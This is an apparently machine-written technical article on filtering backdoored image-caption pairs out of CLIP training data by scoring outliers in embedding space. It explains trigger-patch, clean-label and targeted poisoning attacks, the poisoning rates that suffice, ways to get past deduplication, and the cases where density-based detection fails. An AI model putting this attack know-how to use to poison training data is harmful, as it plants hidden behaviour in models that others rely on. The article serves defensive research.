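# Finding backdoored image-caption pairs by outlier detection in embedding space before contrastive training

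## Backdoored image-caption pairs and the case for filtering them out

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. Whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, the model gives an output that an attacker chose in advance; on all other inputs it behaves normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by slipping a few altered examples into its training data. Models trained on captioned images from the web are easy to attack this way, since nobody looks through millions of images before training starts. One defence is to find the altered pairs and delete them first. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) do this with outlier detection in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They turn every image into a vector, score how isolated it is from its neighbours, and remove the pairs whose images are most isolated.

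### How CLIP learns from pairs

The model under attack is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it on 400 million images and the text that came with them on the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors called embeddings. Both kinds of embedding are in the same space, so one can measure how close an image is to a sentence.

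Training is a matching game. The model receives a batch of N pairs and has to work out which of the N × N possible pairings are the N real ones. Write $z_i^x$ for the embedding of the i-th image and $z_i^t$ for the embedding of its caption. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i^x,\,z_i^t)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i^x,\,z_k^t)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i^x,\,z_i^t)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_k^x,\,z_i^t)/\tau}}\right]
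$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The left-hand fraction compares an image's similarity to its own caption (top) with its similarity to every caption in the batch (bottom). It works as the probability that the model picks the right caption, and it approaches 1 only if the true caption is close and the others are far away. The right-hand fraction does the same for one caption and every image in the batch. The temperature τ, which is learned with the model's other parameters, sets how much a given gap in similarity affects the fractions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step pushed apart more than a billion wrong pairings.

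Contrastive training uses no categories. To sort pictures into categories after training, a user writes a caption for each category ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog") and assigns each picture to the caption whose embedding is nearest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification, and backdoors usually show up during it.

### How an attacker poisons a pair

Suppose the attacker wants triggered images to come out as "banana". They take an ordinary photograph x, of a deer for instance, and paste the trigger Δ over part of it:

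$$x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m)\odot x$$

The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A common trigger is a checkerboard patch of 16 × 16 pixels, about half a percent of a 224 × 224 image. The attacker then replaces the caption with one that names a banana, and repeats this with other photographs. Since the resulting pairs share only the patch in the image and the banana in the caption, the model can easily lower its loss by associating the two.

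Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that the loss only requires the image and caption embeddings to end up close. Training could achieve this by moving the caption's embedding towards the deer image's, which would leave the image encoder clean. To prevent this, they collected many different captions containing the target word from the dataset, since moving one visual feature is simpler than moving the embeddings of all those captions.

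Anyone who inspected a picture of a deer captioned as a banana would notice the mismatch. A clean-label attack avoids this problem by adding the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target and leaving the captions unchanged. The plain version of this attack works poorly in ordinary supervised learning, where every image has one label from a fixed list. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found that even at 25% poisoning, only one class passed 50% attack success. The network could recognise the images from their content without relying on the trigger, so the researchers had to distort the images slightly first to make them harder to classify. CLIP seems easier to attack this way. Huang and colleagues put a plain patch on the images in 0.07% of the pairs and got 95% success with a ResNet-50 image encoder, a convolutional network, but only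 19% with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker adds one image to the dataset many times, each time with a different caption naming the target label. The trained model then misclassifies that image, but the attacker gains no control over how it classifies other images. Dataset builders remove exact duplicates, but Carlini and Terzis note that adding a little random noise to each copy evades this check.

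### How few pairs are enough

Carlini and Terzis first demonstrated the threat to CLIP. They worked mainly with Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of about 3 million captioned web images, and trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 encoders on poisoned copies of it. Training each model took roughly 100 GPU-hours. For targeted poisoning, they picked a random image and a random class from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, and measured how often the attack worked over 32 models. It succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs out of 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 pairs in a 15-million-image subset of the photo collection YFCC.

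Backdoors took more poisoned pairs. With 300, or 0.01% of the dataset, half of the attempts on the zero-shot classifier succeeded, and none of the poisoned models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy on clean images. Carlini and Terzis also found that the embeddings of two images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 typically for two unrelated natural images. Every later attempt to find poisons by their position in embedding space relies on some version of this high similarity between patched images.

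They then varied the set-up, using this similarity as a cheaper stand-in for attack success:

- A fixed 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and of 3 million. With 75 pairs the effect held up to a million and weakened at two and three million.
- Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never picked up the backdoor, one with 5 million did so erratically, and one with 30 million did so every time.
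- A 2 × 2 patch was too small, while a 4 × 4 patch already worked.

The dataset-size result is worrying because the attack's success seems to depend more on the number of poisoned pairs than on their share of the dataset. If so, collecting more clean data is a weak defence.

The figure of 0.01% is now often repeated, but it needs qualification. Huang and colleagues describe almost perfect attack success at that rate, and in their own runs the patch did reach 100% with ResNet-50. But they used ten times as many poisoned pairs for ViT-B/16 and for the subtler triggers they tried on ResNet-50, such as a photo filter or a faint overlaid picture. Even with the extra poisoned pairs, single triggers of this subtler kind succeeded between 67% and 98% of the time.

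Supervised backdoor attacks generally require poisoning 1% to 10% of the training data, compared with the 0.01% reported for contrastive training, but there are exceptions. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues backdoored a face-recognition system with over 90% success using about 50 images among some 600,000, which is below 0.01%. A more reliable difference is how the data is gathered. People label supervised datasets, so an attacker must get poisoned examples past them. Web captions go straight into training, and according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), $1,000 spent on expired domains could buy control of at least 0.01% of a large web dataset.

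### What each side knows

In the usual threat model, the attacker can add or alter some pairs but cannot interfere with training or the finished model. The defender runs the training and holds all the data, but does not know the trigger, the target, the poisoning rate, or which pairs are poisoned. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the defender's task harder by also assuming that the defender does not know whether any pairs are poisoned at all, and that the attacker has read the public literature on defences.

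Most detectors from supervised learning need classes, which captioned data does not have. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, train a network on the suspect data, group its internal activations by label and split each group into two clusters. In a poisoned speed-limit class, for example, one cluster holds real speed-limit signs and a smaller one holds stop signs with a sticker on them. For each class, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, find the direction along which the representations vary most and remove the examples that lie furthest out along it.

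One could run such a method on the whole dataset as if it were a single class, but the condition under which it is proven to work would be much harder to meet. Tran and colleagues prove that their approach separates poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² bounds the variance within each group. Their CIFAR-10 attack poisoned 5% of one class, for which the bound is 120σ². If 0.01% of an undivided dataset is poisoned, the bound is 60,000σ², so the means would have to be about 22 times further apart for the same σ². σ² would also be larger, because a whole web dataset varies more than one class does. Labels make the condition easier to meet by letting the method examine one class at a time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work on an undivided dataset.

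In captioned data, the closest equivalent of a wrong label is a caption that does not fit its image. Some filters look for such mismatches, but many clean web captions also fit their images badly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, found that the image-caption similarities of clean and poisoned pairs overlap substantially. Training loss could also help identify poisoned pairs without labels. In supervised learning, backdoored examples tend to have unusually low loss. In CLIP, though, the loss on a pair depends on which other pairs are in its batch, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this noise hides the signal.

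Filtering is only one of four points at which a defender can intervene. Robust training keeps the poisoned data and changes the training procedure. RoCLIP, from *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), re-pairs images and captions during training and held one backdoor to a 0.33% success rate in a test on 100,000 pairs. Repair starts from a model that already has the backdoor. *CleanCLIP* (2023) fine-tunes on 100,000 trusted pairs and reduced the success rates of four attacks to 11% or less, whereas applying the same training objectives to the poisoned data from the start left three of the four above 88%. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates below 1% across six attacks and two encoders, but it also needs a clean dataset. Test-time checks look for triggered inputs as they arrive, and may be the only option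 for someone who can only query a frozen encoder, the situation in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026). Filtering cleans the dataset once for every model later trained on it, but it can't help someone who has downloaded a model already trained on bad data.

### How to tell whether a filter works

A filter scores each pair by how suspicious it is, and the defender deletes every pair that scores above some threshold. Suppose a dataset has 200,000 clean pairs and 20 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 0.01%. Eighteen of the poisoned pairs score above every clean pair, one scores below 2,000 clean pairs, and one scores below 120,000.

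Recall is the share of poisoned pairs that the filter catches. A threshold just below the nineteenth poison's score catches 19 of 20, a recall of 95%, and also flags 2,000 clean pairs, or 1% of them. That 1% is the FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% recall. Chen and colleagues use the stricter standard of 100% recall, which here would mean flagging 60% of the clean data to catch the last poison.

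AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Eighteen poisons score higher than all the clean pairs, one scores higher than 99% of them, and one scores higher than 40%, so the AUC is (18 + 0.99 + 0.40) / 20, or about 0.97. Poisons are so rare that a filter with an AUC this high still deletes mostly clean pairs. At 95% recall, fewer than one in a hundred of the 2,019 deleted pairs is poisoned.

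The defender ultimately cares about the attack success rate (ASR). To measure it, one trains a model on the pairs left after filtering, adds the trigger to test images that do not already show the target, and calculates the fraction that the model classifies as the target. If the target is "banana" and the model classifies 30 out of 1,000 such images as "banana", the ASR is 3%.

The recall needed for a low ASR depends on the attack. If a backdoor attack uses 300 pairs in CC3M, a filter with 95% recall leaves 15, well under the 75 at which the effect was already weakening in a dataset of that size. The same recall also leaves 15 pairs if a targeted poisoning attack uses 300 copies of one image, but Carlini and Terzis needed only three for that kind of attack.

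## How local density scores measure isolation

The outlier scores a filter can apply to embeddings come from data mining and work on any points with distances between them. They all estimate how crowded a point's surroundings are. They differ in what they compare that estimate with, so the same poisoned image can rank near the top under one score and in the middle under another.

### Comparing a point with its neighbours

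The simplest score is k-dist. For a whole number k, k-dist(q) is the distance from the point q to its k-th nearest neighbour, not counting q itself. This distance is larger when the points around q are sparser.

A single k-dist threshold can fail when some parts of the dataset are denser than others. Suppose 101 points lie on a line between 0 and 1, spaced 0.01 apart, and nine more lie at the whole numbers from 5 to 13. Another point, A, lies at 1.05, just outside the dense group. For k = 2, A's neighbours are 0.05 and 0.06 away, so its k-dist is 0.06. The point M at 9, in the middle of the sparse group, has a k-dist of 1, although nothing about it is unusual. Any threshold low enough to flag A also flags the entire sparse group.

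In 2000, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, made this argument with a similar picture of 502 points in two dimensions. The method they criticised flags a point if too few others lie within a fixed radius. They showed that no setting of it could flag the point beside the dense group and spare the sparse one. Their remedy, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares each point's density with the densities around its own neighbours. It takes three steps:

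$$
\mathrm{reach}_k(p,o)=\max\{k\text{-dist}(o),\;d(p,o)\}
$$

$$
\mathrm{lrd}_k(p)=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(p)}\mathrm{reach}_k(p,o)\right)^{-1}
\qquad
\mathrm{LOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(q)}
$$

Here d(p, o) is the distance between p and o, and NN_k(p) is the set of p's k nearest neighbours. The reachability distance, reach, is the larger of d(p, o) and o's k-dist, which evens out random variation among points that are close together. The local reachability density, lrd, is one divided by the average reachability distance, so it is high where points are crowded. LOF is the average density of q's neighbours divided by the density of q.

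On the line, A's average reachability distance is 0.055 and that of each of its neighbours is 0.015, which gives A a LOF of about 3.7. M has a LOF of 1 because its neighbours are as thinly spread as it is. Breunig and colleagues proved that LOF stays close to 1 for points deep inside a cluster of even density. They also gave bounds for other points. For example, if q's reachability distances are all at least four times the largest of its neighbours' reachability distances and at most six times the smallest, then q's LOF is between 4 and 6.

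LOF is somewhat laborious, since scoring q requires the k-dists of its neighbours' neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) uses 1/k-dist as the density instead, so only the k-dists of q and its neighbours matter:

$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}
$$

With k = 2, a query q might have a k-dist of 0.6 and two neighbours with k-dists of 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing q's k-dist by each neighbour's gives 2 and 3, so SLOF is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5.

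Leaving out the reachability distance makes the results less stable on inliers, according to Schubert's *Class SimplifiedLOF*, the documentation of a software implementation. It may not save much time either. In tests on datasets of 1,600 points in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024), SLOF took 0.064 seconds and LOF 0.065, because finding the neighbours takes most of the computation. The name SLOF also covers two slightly different formulas. *Generalized Outlier Detection with Flexible Kernel Density Estimates*, by Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel, describes a version that uses the plain distances to all k neighbours, whereas Anderberg and colleagues and Huang and colleagues use the k-dist version above.

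### Correcting for dimension

SLOF compares distances, but density is the number of points per unit of volume. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. The same ratio of k-dists can therefore correspond to a small or a very large difference in density, depending on the number of dimensions.

The relevant dimension is usually not the length of the embedding vector. Points spread over a flat sheet behave like two-dimensional data even if the sheet lies in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Houle (2017), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality I*, put on a firm theoretical footing, measures this around a single point x. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x, and F′(r) its rate of change. Then

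$$
\mathrm{LID}(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}
$$

The fraction divides the percentage growth in F by the percentage growth in r. If increasing the radius by 1% takes in about 2% more points, the LID is 2. The LID doesn't have to be a whole number.

Nobody knows F for a real dataset, so one estimates LID from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest neighbours. A common form of the maximum-likelihood estimate is

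$$
\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}
$$

Neighbours at distances 0.5 and 1 give an LID estimate of about 2.9, while neighbours at 0.9 and 1 give about 19. Two neighbours are far too few in practice, since estimators of this kind generally need about a hundred. A point far from everything tends to get a high estimate because all its neighbours are about equally distant, so Huang and colleagues could try LID itself as an outlier score. They estimated it from 16 neighbours. When they varied the number of neighbours, k, from 16 to 256, LID's performance was much less stable than that of k-dist, SLOF or the dimensionality-aware score, DAO.

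DAO, from Anderberg and colleagues, is SLOF with each ratio raised to the LID of the neighbour:

$$
\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(o)}
$$

If the neighbours in the earlier example have LIDs of 4 and 3, the ratios of 2 and 3 become 2⁴ = 16 and 3³ = 27, and DAO is (16 + 27)/2 = 21.5.

The exponent turns a ratio of distances into a ratio of densities. The neighbour with a k-dist of 0.3 has two points within 0.3 of it. At a LID of 4, doubling the radius should include 16 times as many points, or 32 within 0.6. The query has only two points within 0.6, so at that radius the neighbour's surroundings are 16 times as dense as the query's. SLOF would give a ratio of 2, which is correct only if the data around the neighbour is one-dimensional.

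The exponent can change the order of the scores when LID varies between regions. If LID were the same everywhere, the exponent would inflate the scores but mostly preserve their order. For example, a point whose ratios are all 2, in a region with a LID of 3, scores 2 under SLOF and 8 under DAO. A point whose ratios are all 1.2, in a region with a LID of 20, scores 1.2 under SLOF and about 38 under DAO. SLOF therefore ranks the first point higher, while DAO ranks the second higher.

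Anderberg and colleagues tested the correction on 480 artificial datasets, each containing one 8-dimensional cluster and another with 2 to 32 dimensions. When both clusters had 8 dimensions, DAO, LOF, SLOF and k-dist did equally well. As the difference in dimension grew, the other three fell behind DAO. The gap grew fastest for k-dist, by almost 0.01 of AUC per dimension of difference. On 393 real datasets, DAO also ranked best on average, and its lead tended to be larger where LID varied more. However, the researchers used whichever k worked best for each method on each dataset, which a defender cannot do without knowing which pairs are poisoned.

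Errors in the LID estimates also affect DAO scores. For a ratio of 3, estimating the LID as 4 instead of 3 changes the result from 3³ = 27 to 3⁴ = 81. On the artificial datasets, DAO sometimes did worse than SLOF and LOF when it used an LID estimator based on a learned density model. On CLIP embeddings from a ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between DAO and SLOF, so adjusting for LID may matter less for detecting backdoors than the theory suggests.

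### A global method for comparison

Isolation forest, which Huang and colleagues ran with 100 trees, finds outliers by cutting the data at random, without using neighbours or distances. Each tree picks a coordinate at random, cuts the data at a random value between that coordinate's minimum and maximum, and repeats this within each part. Points that end up alone after few cuts, averaged over the trees, count as outliers.

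We can calculate the average number of cuts exactly for the line of 111 points, since a cut is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. If the trees grow until every point is alone, isolating M takes about 4.8 cuts and isolating A takes about 6.0. Isolation forest therefore ranks M, an ordinary member of the sparse group, as more anomalous than A, the point outside the dense group. SLOF gives M a score of 1 and A a score of 4.5, the highest in the dataset.

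A global method is adequate if the poisoned images lie far from all the clean ones, and Anderberg and colleagues note that k-dist does well on data with many such outliers. Local scores matter if clean images vary a lot in how densely they cluster, because a global method would then fill the top of the list with clean images of rarer subjects.

### Lone points, small groups and near-duplicates

The word "anomaly" covers several arrangements of points that these methods treat very differently. A lone point has nothing near it. The members of a small, tight group are close to one another but far from everything else. A group of near-duplicates, such as lightly edited copies of one photograph, may lie in the middle of ordinary data and is unusual only in its density.

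All six methods tend to pick out the lone point. For the small group, the result depends on whether k reaches beyond it. Suppose that k is 16, that ordinary points have a k-dist of 1, and that a group of 10 lies at a distance of 5 from them. Each member has nine companions among its 16 neighbours. Their k-dists are also about 5, so they contribute ratios of 1, and only the seven ordinary neighbours contribute ratios of 5. SLOF is (9 × 1 + 7 × 5)/16 = 2.75. The same calculation for other sizes, with a LID of 3 for the ordinary neighbours, gives:

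| Points in the group | k-dist | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a lone point) | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.75 | 55 |
| 16 | 5 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| 17 or more | tiny | about 1 | about 1 |

LOF is roughly equal to SLOF here. k-dist keeps its full value until the group has more than k members and then drops sharply, while SLOF declines well before that. DAO also declines, but it gives more weight to a few large ratios. An ordinary point with 16 ratios of 1.25 has the same SLOF as a member of the 16-point group but a lower DAO, about 2.

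LID fails on small groups. If a point's nine companions in the group of 10 are a tenth as far away as its seven ordinary neighbours, its estimate drops to about 0.8, which makes it look like an inlier. Isolation forest separates the group from the rest of the data in a few cuts but needs more to separate its members from one another. It does better if each tree uses only a small sample of the data, since the sample may then contain just one member of the group.

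Breunig and colleagues showed how much the choice of k matters using a dataset with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. Members of the smallest group were strong outliers for k from 10 to 35. From k = 36, the neighbourhoods of points in the 35-point group began to include members of the 10-point group, and the two groups behaved roughly alike. At k = 45, the combined size of the two groups, their neighbourhoods began to include points from the large group, and all 45 points began to look like outliers. Scores in the large group stayed near 1 throughout.

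They advised computing LOF over a range of k and keeping each point's highest score. The range should start at 10 or more, to avoid random fluctuations, and end at the size of the largest group one would still want to flag. Huang and colleagues used a single value, k = 16, but they looked for neighbours in a random batch rather than the whole dataset, so the relevant count is the number of related poisons in the same batch.

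Density ratios miss near-duplicates inside ordinary data at any k. If there are more than k copies, each one's nearest neighbours are other copies with equally tiny k-dists, so the ratios are close to 1. If there are fewer, each copy's kth neighbour is an ordinary point nearby, so its k-dist is ordinary too. Isolation forest needs many cuts to separate the copies, so it ranks them among the least anomalous points. Anderberg and colleagues point out that a density ratio below 1 can also indicate abnormal concentration, though they only pursue values above 1. Looking for low ratios would not find a large group of copies, because the ratios inside it are about 1, but sorting by the smallest k-dist would. Schubert and colleagues note more generally that standard outlier methods look for sparse areas, and they offer a method that can be adapted to look for concentrations.

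Near-duplicates can also raise the scores of the points around them. If an ordinary point has a k-dist of 0.5 and one of its neighbours has a k-dist of 0.001, the ratio for that neighbour is 500. If the neighbour has enough exact copies, its k-dist is zero and the point's score is infinite. Breunig and colleagues assumed there were no duplicates, and suggested counting only neighbours at distinct positions if there were. Anderberg and colleagues removed duplicates from their real datasets before testing.

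### High dimensions

CLIP embeddings have 1,024 dimensions for the ResNet-50 that Huang and colleagues trained and 512 for their ViT-B/16. Distance-based methods have a reputation for working poorly in such high-dimensional spaces, because distances between random points become more similar as dimensions are added. In his doctoral thesis, Schubert calculated scores for 10,000 random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, with k = 50. As dimensions were added, the k-dists became more similar and the LOF scores quickly approached 1.

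But those points all came from the same distribution, so there were no real outliers to find. Schubert then added one, placing it at 0.9 in every coordinate while the other points were spread evenly between 0 and 1. No single coordinate was enough to identify it, but each added dimension contributed a little more evidence, so it became easier to detect as the number of dimensions grew. At 1,000 dimensions, it was further from every ordinary point than any two ordinary points were from each other. Dimensions in which the outlier resembles the other points add only noise, and Schubert concluded that the difficulty of detection depends roughly on the amount of signal relative to noise.

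Another effect in high dimensions is hubness, in which a few points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. A local score then compares many points with the same few hubs, so an unusual k-dist at one hub can distort the scores of all the points compared with it.

Having many embedding dimensions therefore doesn't in itself prevent detection. The extra dimensions help the defender if a trigger shifts an image's embedding consistently along many of them. If the trigger shifts the embedding along only a few, ordinary variation among clean images in the other dimensions can hide the shift.

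## Why a tight cluster of triggered images can look isolated

Huang and colleagues describe the embeddings of triggered images as a tight cluster, which forms because the model learns to respond to the trigger more than to the rest of the picture. The detector can still find these images by their unusually sparse surroundings because it compares each image with only a small random sample of the dataset, and at low poisoning rates that sample usually contains no other triggered image.

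### From a suspect dataset to a list of scores

The defender first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, including the poisoned pairs, which takes far more computation than the scoring. This model has to learn the backdoor, because an encoder that had not learned to respond to the patch would probably embed a patched image of a deer near other deer images.

The defender then shuffles the dataset and processes it in batches of 2,048 pairs. The detector model embeds each batch, and a program measures the Euclidean distance from every image to the reference points in the same batch. In the published algorithm, the reference points are the embeddings of the batch's images and captions. The example in the code's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples* reproduces, uses only images. The difference may not matter much, because CLIP models tend to keep images and captions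 in separate parts of the space, so an image's nearest neighbours are mostly other images. The arithmetic below counts only images.

In one pass through the dataset, the program finds each image's 16 nearest reference points and calculates a score such as SLOF or DAO from the distances. The defender then deletes the pairs with the highest scores and trains the final model on the rest.

Working in batches saves a great deal of computation. Huang and colleagues could still download 2.3 million of the CC3M pairs. Splitting these into about 1,100 batches requires 4.7 billion image-to-image distances, while comparing every image with every other would require 5.3 trillion.

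The batches also thin out the cluster, which the detector depends on. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, those 2.3 million pairs include 230 triggered images. If the program searched the whole dataset for neighbours, all 16 neighbours of a triggered image could be other triggered images, and its SLOF would be about 1. The batches therefore have to be random. If an attacker bought one expired domain, all their images might be adjacent in the dataset, and a batch taken in file order could contain most of the cluster.

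### The argument and its arithmetic

The explanation for why the detector works rests on three premises:

- Triggered images lie close to one another.
- The region they share lies far from clean images.
- A random batch rarely contains enough triggered images to fill one another's neighbourhoods.

If all this holds, at least some of a triggered image's 16 neighbours are distant clean images. Those clean images have closer neighbours of their own, so they have smaller k-dists than the triggered image, whose SLOF is therefore above 1.

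If a triggered image is alone in its batch, its score doesn't depend on whether there are hundreds like it elsewhere in the dataset. It looks isolated because learning the trigger has moved it away from the other deer and into a region with few clean images.

The small sample also thins out rare clean subjects. A bird species that appears in one picture out of 10,000 is as rare in a batch as a poison at 0.01%. Its pictures will still get ordinary scores if pictures of other birds are close by, so distance from clean data separates poisons from rare clean subjects. Even exact repetition offers little protection. Each of the 798 similar birthday-cake pictures in CC3M shares its batch with, on average, fewer than one of the others.

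For a triggered image in a batch of 2,048, the table shows the expected number of other triggered images in the batch and the probability that there are at least 16, enough to fill that image's neighbourhood.

| Poisoning rate | Other triggered images expected | Chance of at least 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 2 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 20 | 87% |
| 5% | 102 | practically 100% |
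| 10% | 205 | practically 100% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about 81% of triggered images have no triggered companion. The expected number of companions reaches 16 at a rate of 16/2,048, or about 0.8%. Above that rate, SLOF should start to fail, because images in a tight group of more than k members score about 1.

### What happened at higher poisoning rates

SLOF did eventually fail, but at a much higher poisoning rate than this. Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 100.00% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 99.87% at 5%. At 10% it dropped to 63.00%, where random guessing would give 50%.

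Raising k to 256 fixed the failure at 10% and brought the AUC back to 99.99%. This supports the counting argument. There are only about 205 other triggered images to fill the 256 neighbour positions, so about 50 neighbours must be clean images or others outside the cluster. Changing k does not change the embeddings, so the low AUC at 10% must have come from the size of the neighbourhood. The result also shows that SLOF can detect a triggered image even when most of its neighbours are also triggered. If 205 of the 256 ratios are 1 and the other 51 are 1.5, SLOF is only 1.1, but that is enough if clean images score even closer to 1.

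The results at 1% and 5% are harder to explain. At 5%, each triggered image shares its batch with about six times as many other triggered images as its neighbourhood can hold. Suppose every triggered image in the batch has only triggered neighbours. The triggered image with the smallest k-dist then has neighbours whose k-dists are at least as large, so every ratio in its SLOF is at most 1, and so is the average. With about 102 triggered images per batch, roughly 1% of all triggered images would score 1 or less for this reason alone. The AUC could then be 99.87% only if nearly nine in ten clean images scored lower than these, which is very unlikely because clean scores normally fall on both sides of 1.

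So the neighbourhoods probably don't consist only of triggered images, even when there are more than enough triggered images to fill them. At least the most tightly packed triggered images must have some images without the trigger among their 16 neighbours, and those neighbours must lie in denser regions than the triggered images do. The triggered images therefore don't form one compact group whose members are all closer to each other than to anything else.

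The results for LID are consistent with this. Its AUC fell from 99.29% at a poisoning rate of 0.01% to 0.29% at 1%. LID still separated triggered images from clean ones at the higher rate, but in reverse, with a triggered image scoring lower than a clean one in more than 99% of comparisons. A lone triggered image gets a high LID estimate, but a few other triggered images very close to it are enough to lower the estimate.

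If a triggered image's neighbours include some nearby triggered images and some distant clean ones, the image would have both a low LID and a high SLOF, as in the results at 1%. LID is close to useless for a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate, because they should delete the images with the highest estimates at 0.01% but those with the lowest at 1%, and somewhere in between neither choice works.

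It is less clear which images are the outsiders. One possible arrangement, ten equal groups of triggered images with clean images in between, would fit the SLOF results but not LID's AUC of 0.29% at 1%. Each group would have about 10 members in a batch at 5% and 20 at 10%, on either side of k = 16. But at 1% each group would have only about two, and some 13% of triggered images would be the only member of their group in the batch. Those images would still have high LID estimates, which would keep the AUC above 0.29%.

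The cluster may also not be very tight. Carlini and Terzis measured an average similarity of 0.78 between patched images, which corresponds to a distance of 0.66 if the vectors have length 1. Unrelated images, with a similarity of 0.1, are 1.34 apart. Patched images are therefore about half as far apart as unrelated ones, but that may not be close compared with the distance from an image to its nearest neighbours. The points outside the cluster might also be captions, if the batch includes them, or clean pictures of the attacker's target.

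The poisoning-rate results alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. A higher rate puts more triggered images in the batch, but the detector model has also trained on more of them and may embed them differently. The picture that Huang and colleagues use to illustrate sparse neighbourhoods doesn't help much either. It plots a triggered image, a clean image and a random sample with t-SNE, which reduces the embedding space to two dimensions and distorts distances and densities.

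A direct test would keep one detector model fixed, say the one trained at 5%, and score the same triggered images against reference sets that contain 0, 2, 20, 102 and 205 other triggered images. It would also record, for each score, which of the 16 neighbours are triggered, how far away each neighbour is, and each neighbour's own k-dist. If the scores stay high at 102 and the neighbours are a mix of triggered and clean images, the triggered images do not form a compact group. If the scores stay high even though all 16 neighbours are triggered, either the argument above about the smallest k-dist or the assumption about clean scores is wrong.

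### Choosing the batch and k

The documentation that Ecosyste.ms reproduces advises that "the larger the batch, the better", and assumes that a batch has the same poisoning rate as the full dataset. The advice is sound at very low rates, because a larger batch gives clean images closer neighbours while the triggered ones stay isolated. With k fixed at 16, though, it fails once a batch contains enough triggered images to fill one another's nearest-neighbour lists. At a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 2,048 contains about two triggered images and a batch of 16,384 contains about 16. k matters as a share of the batch, so a defender who enlarges the batch eightfold should consider raising k as well.

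Raising k also has a drawback. With k = 256 and a batch of 2,048, a neighbourhood covers an eighth of the batch. Almost every subject is rarer than that, so a clean image's score depends more on how its subject compares with the whole dataset, a comparison that local scores were meant to avoid.

For datasets where the poisoning rate may be high, the documentation also suggests looking for each image's neighbours in a small clean reference set. Triggered images then can't be each other's neighbours, because the set contains none. However, the defender needs reference images they can trust, and these must cover the same subjects as the dataset, or clean pictures of a missing subject will look isolated too.

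### Are triggered images really far from clean ones?

The premise that triggered images lie far from clean data seems to conflict with earlier work. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) found triggered images thoroughly mixed with clean images of the attacker's target. They studied SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, which train an image encoder without captions by teaching it to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture, such as two different crops. Because there is no caption to falsify, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures that already show the target.

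To measure the mixing, the researchers sampled the same number of images from each class and from the triggered images. They then took clean images of the target class from outside this sample, found their nearest neighbours in it, and calculated the fraction that were triggered, which they call the entanglement ratio. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the ratio was around 31%, about as high as the fraction from the target class itself. Random neighbours would give a ratio of about 1%. In ordinary supervised training, triggered images were no more common among the neighbours than images from any unrelated class. The mixing also appeared with three other network architectures, and when the researchers used a patch instead of the main trigger, which changes certain frequencies in the image.

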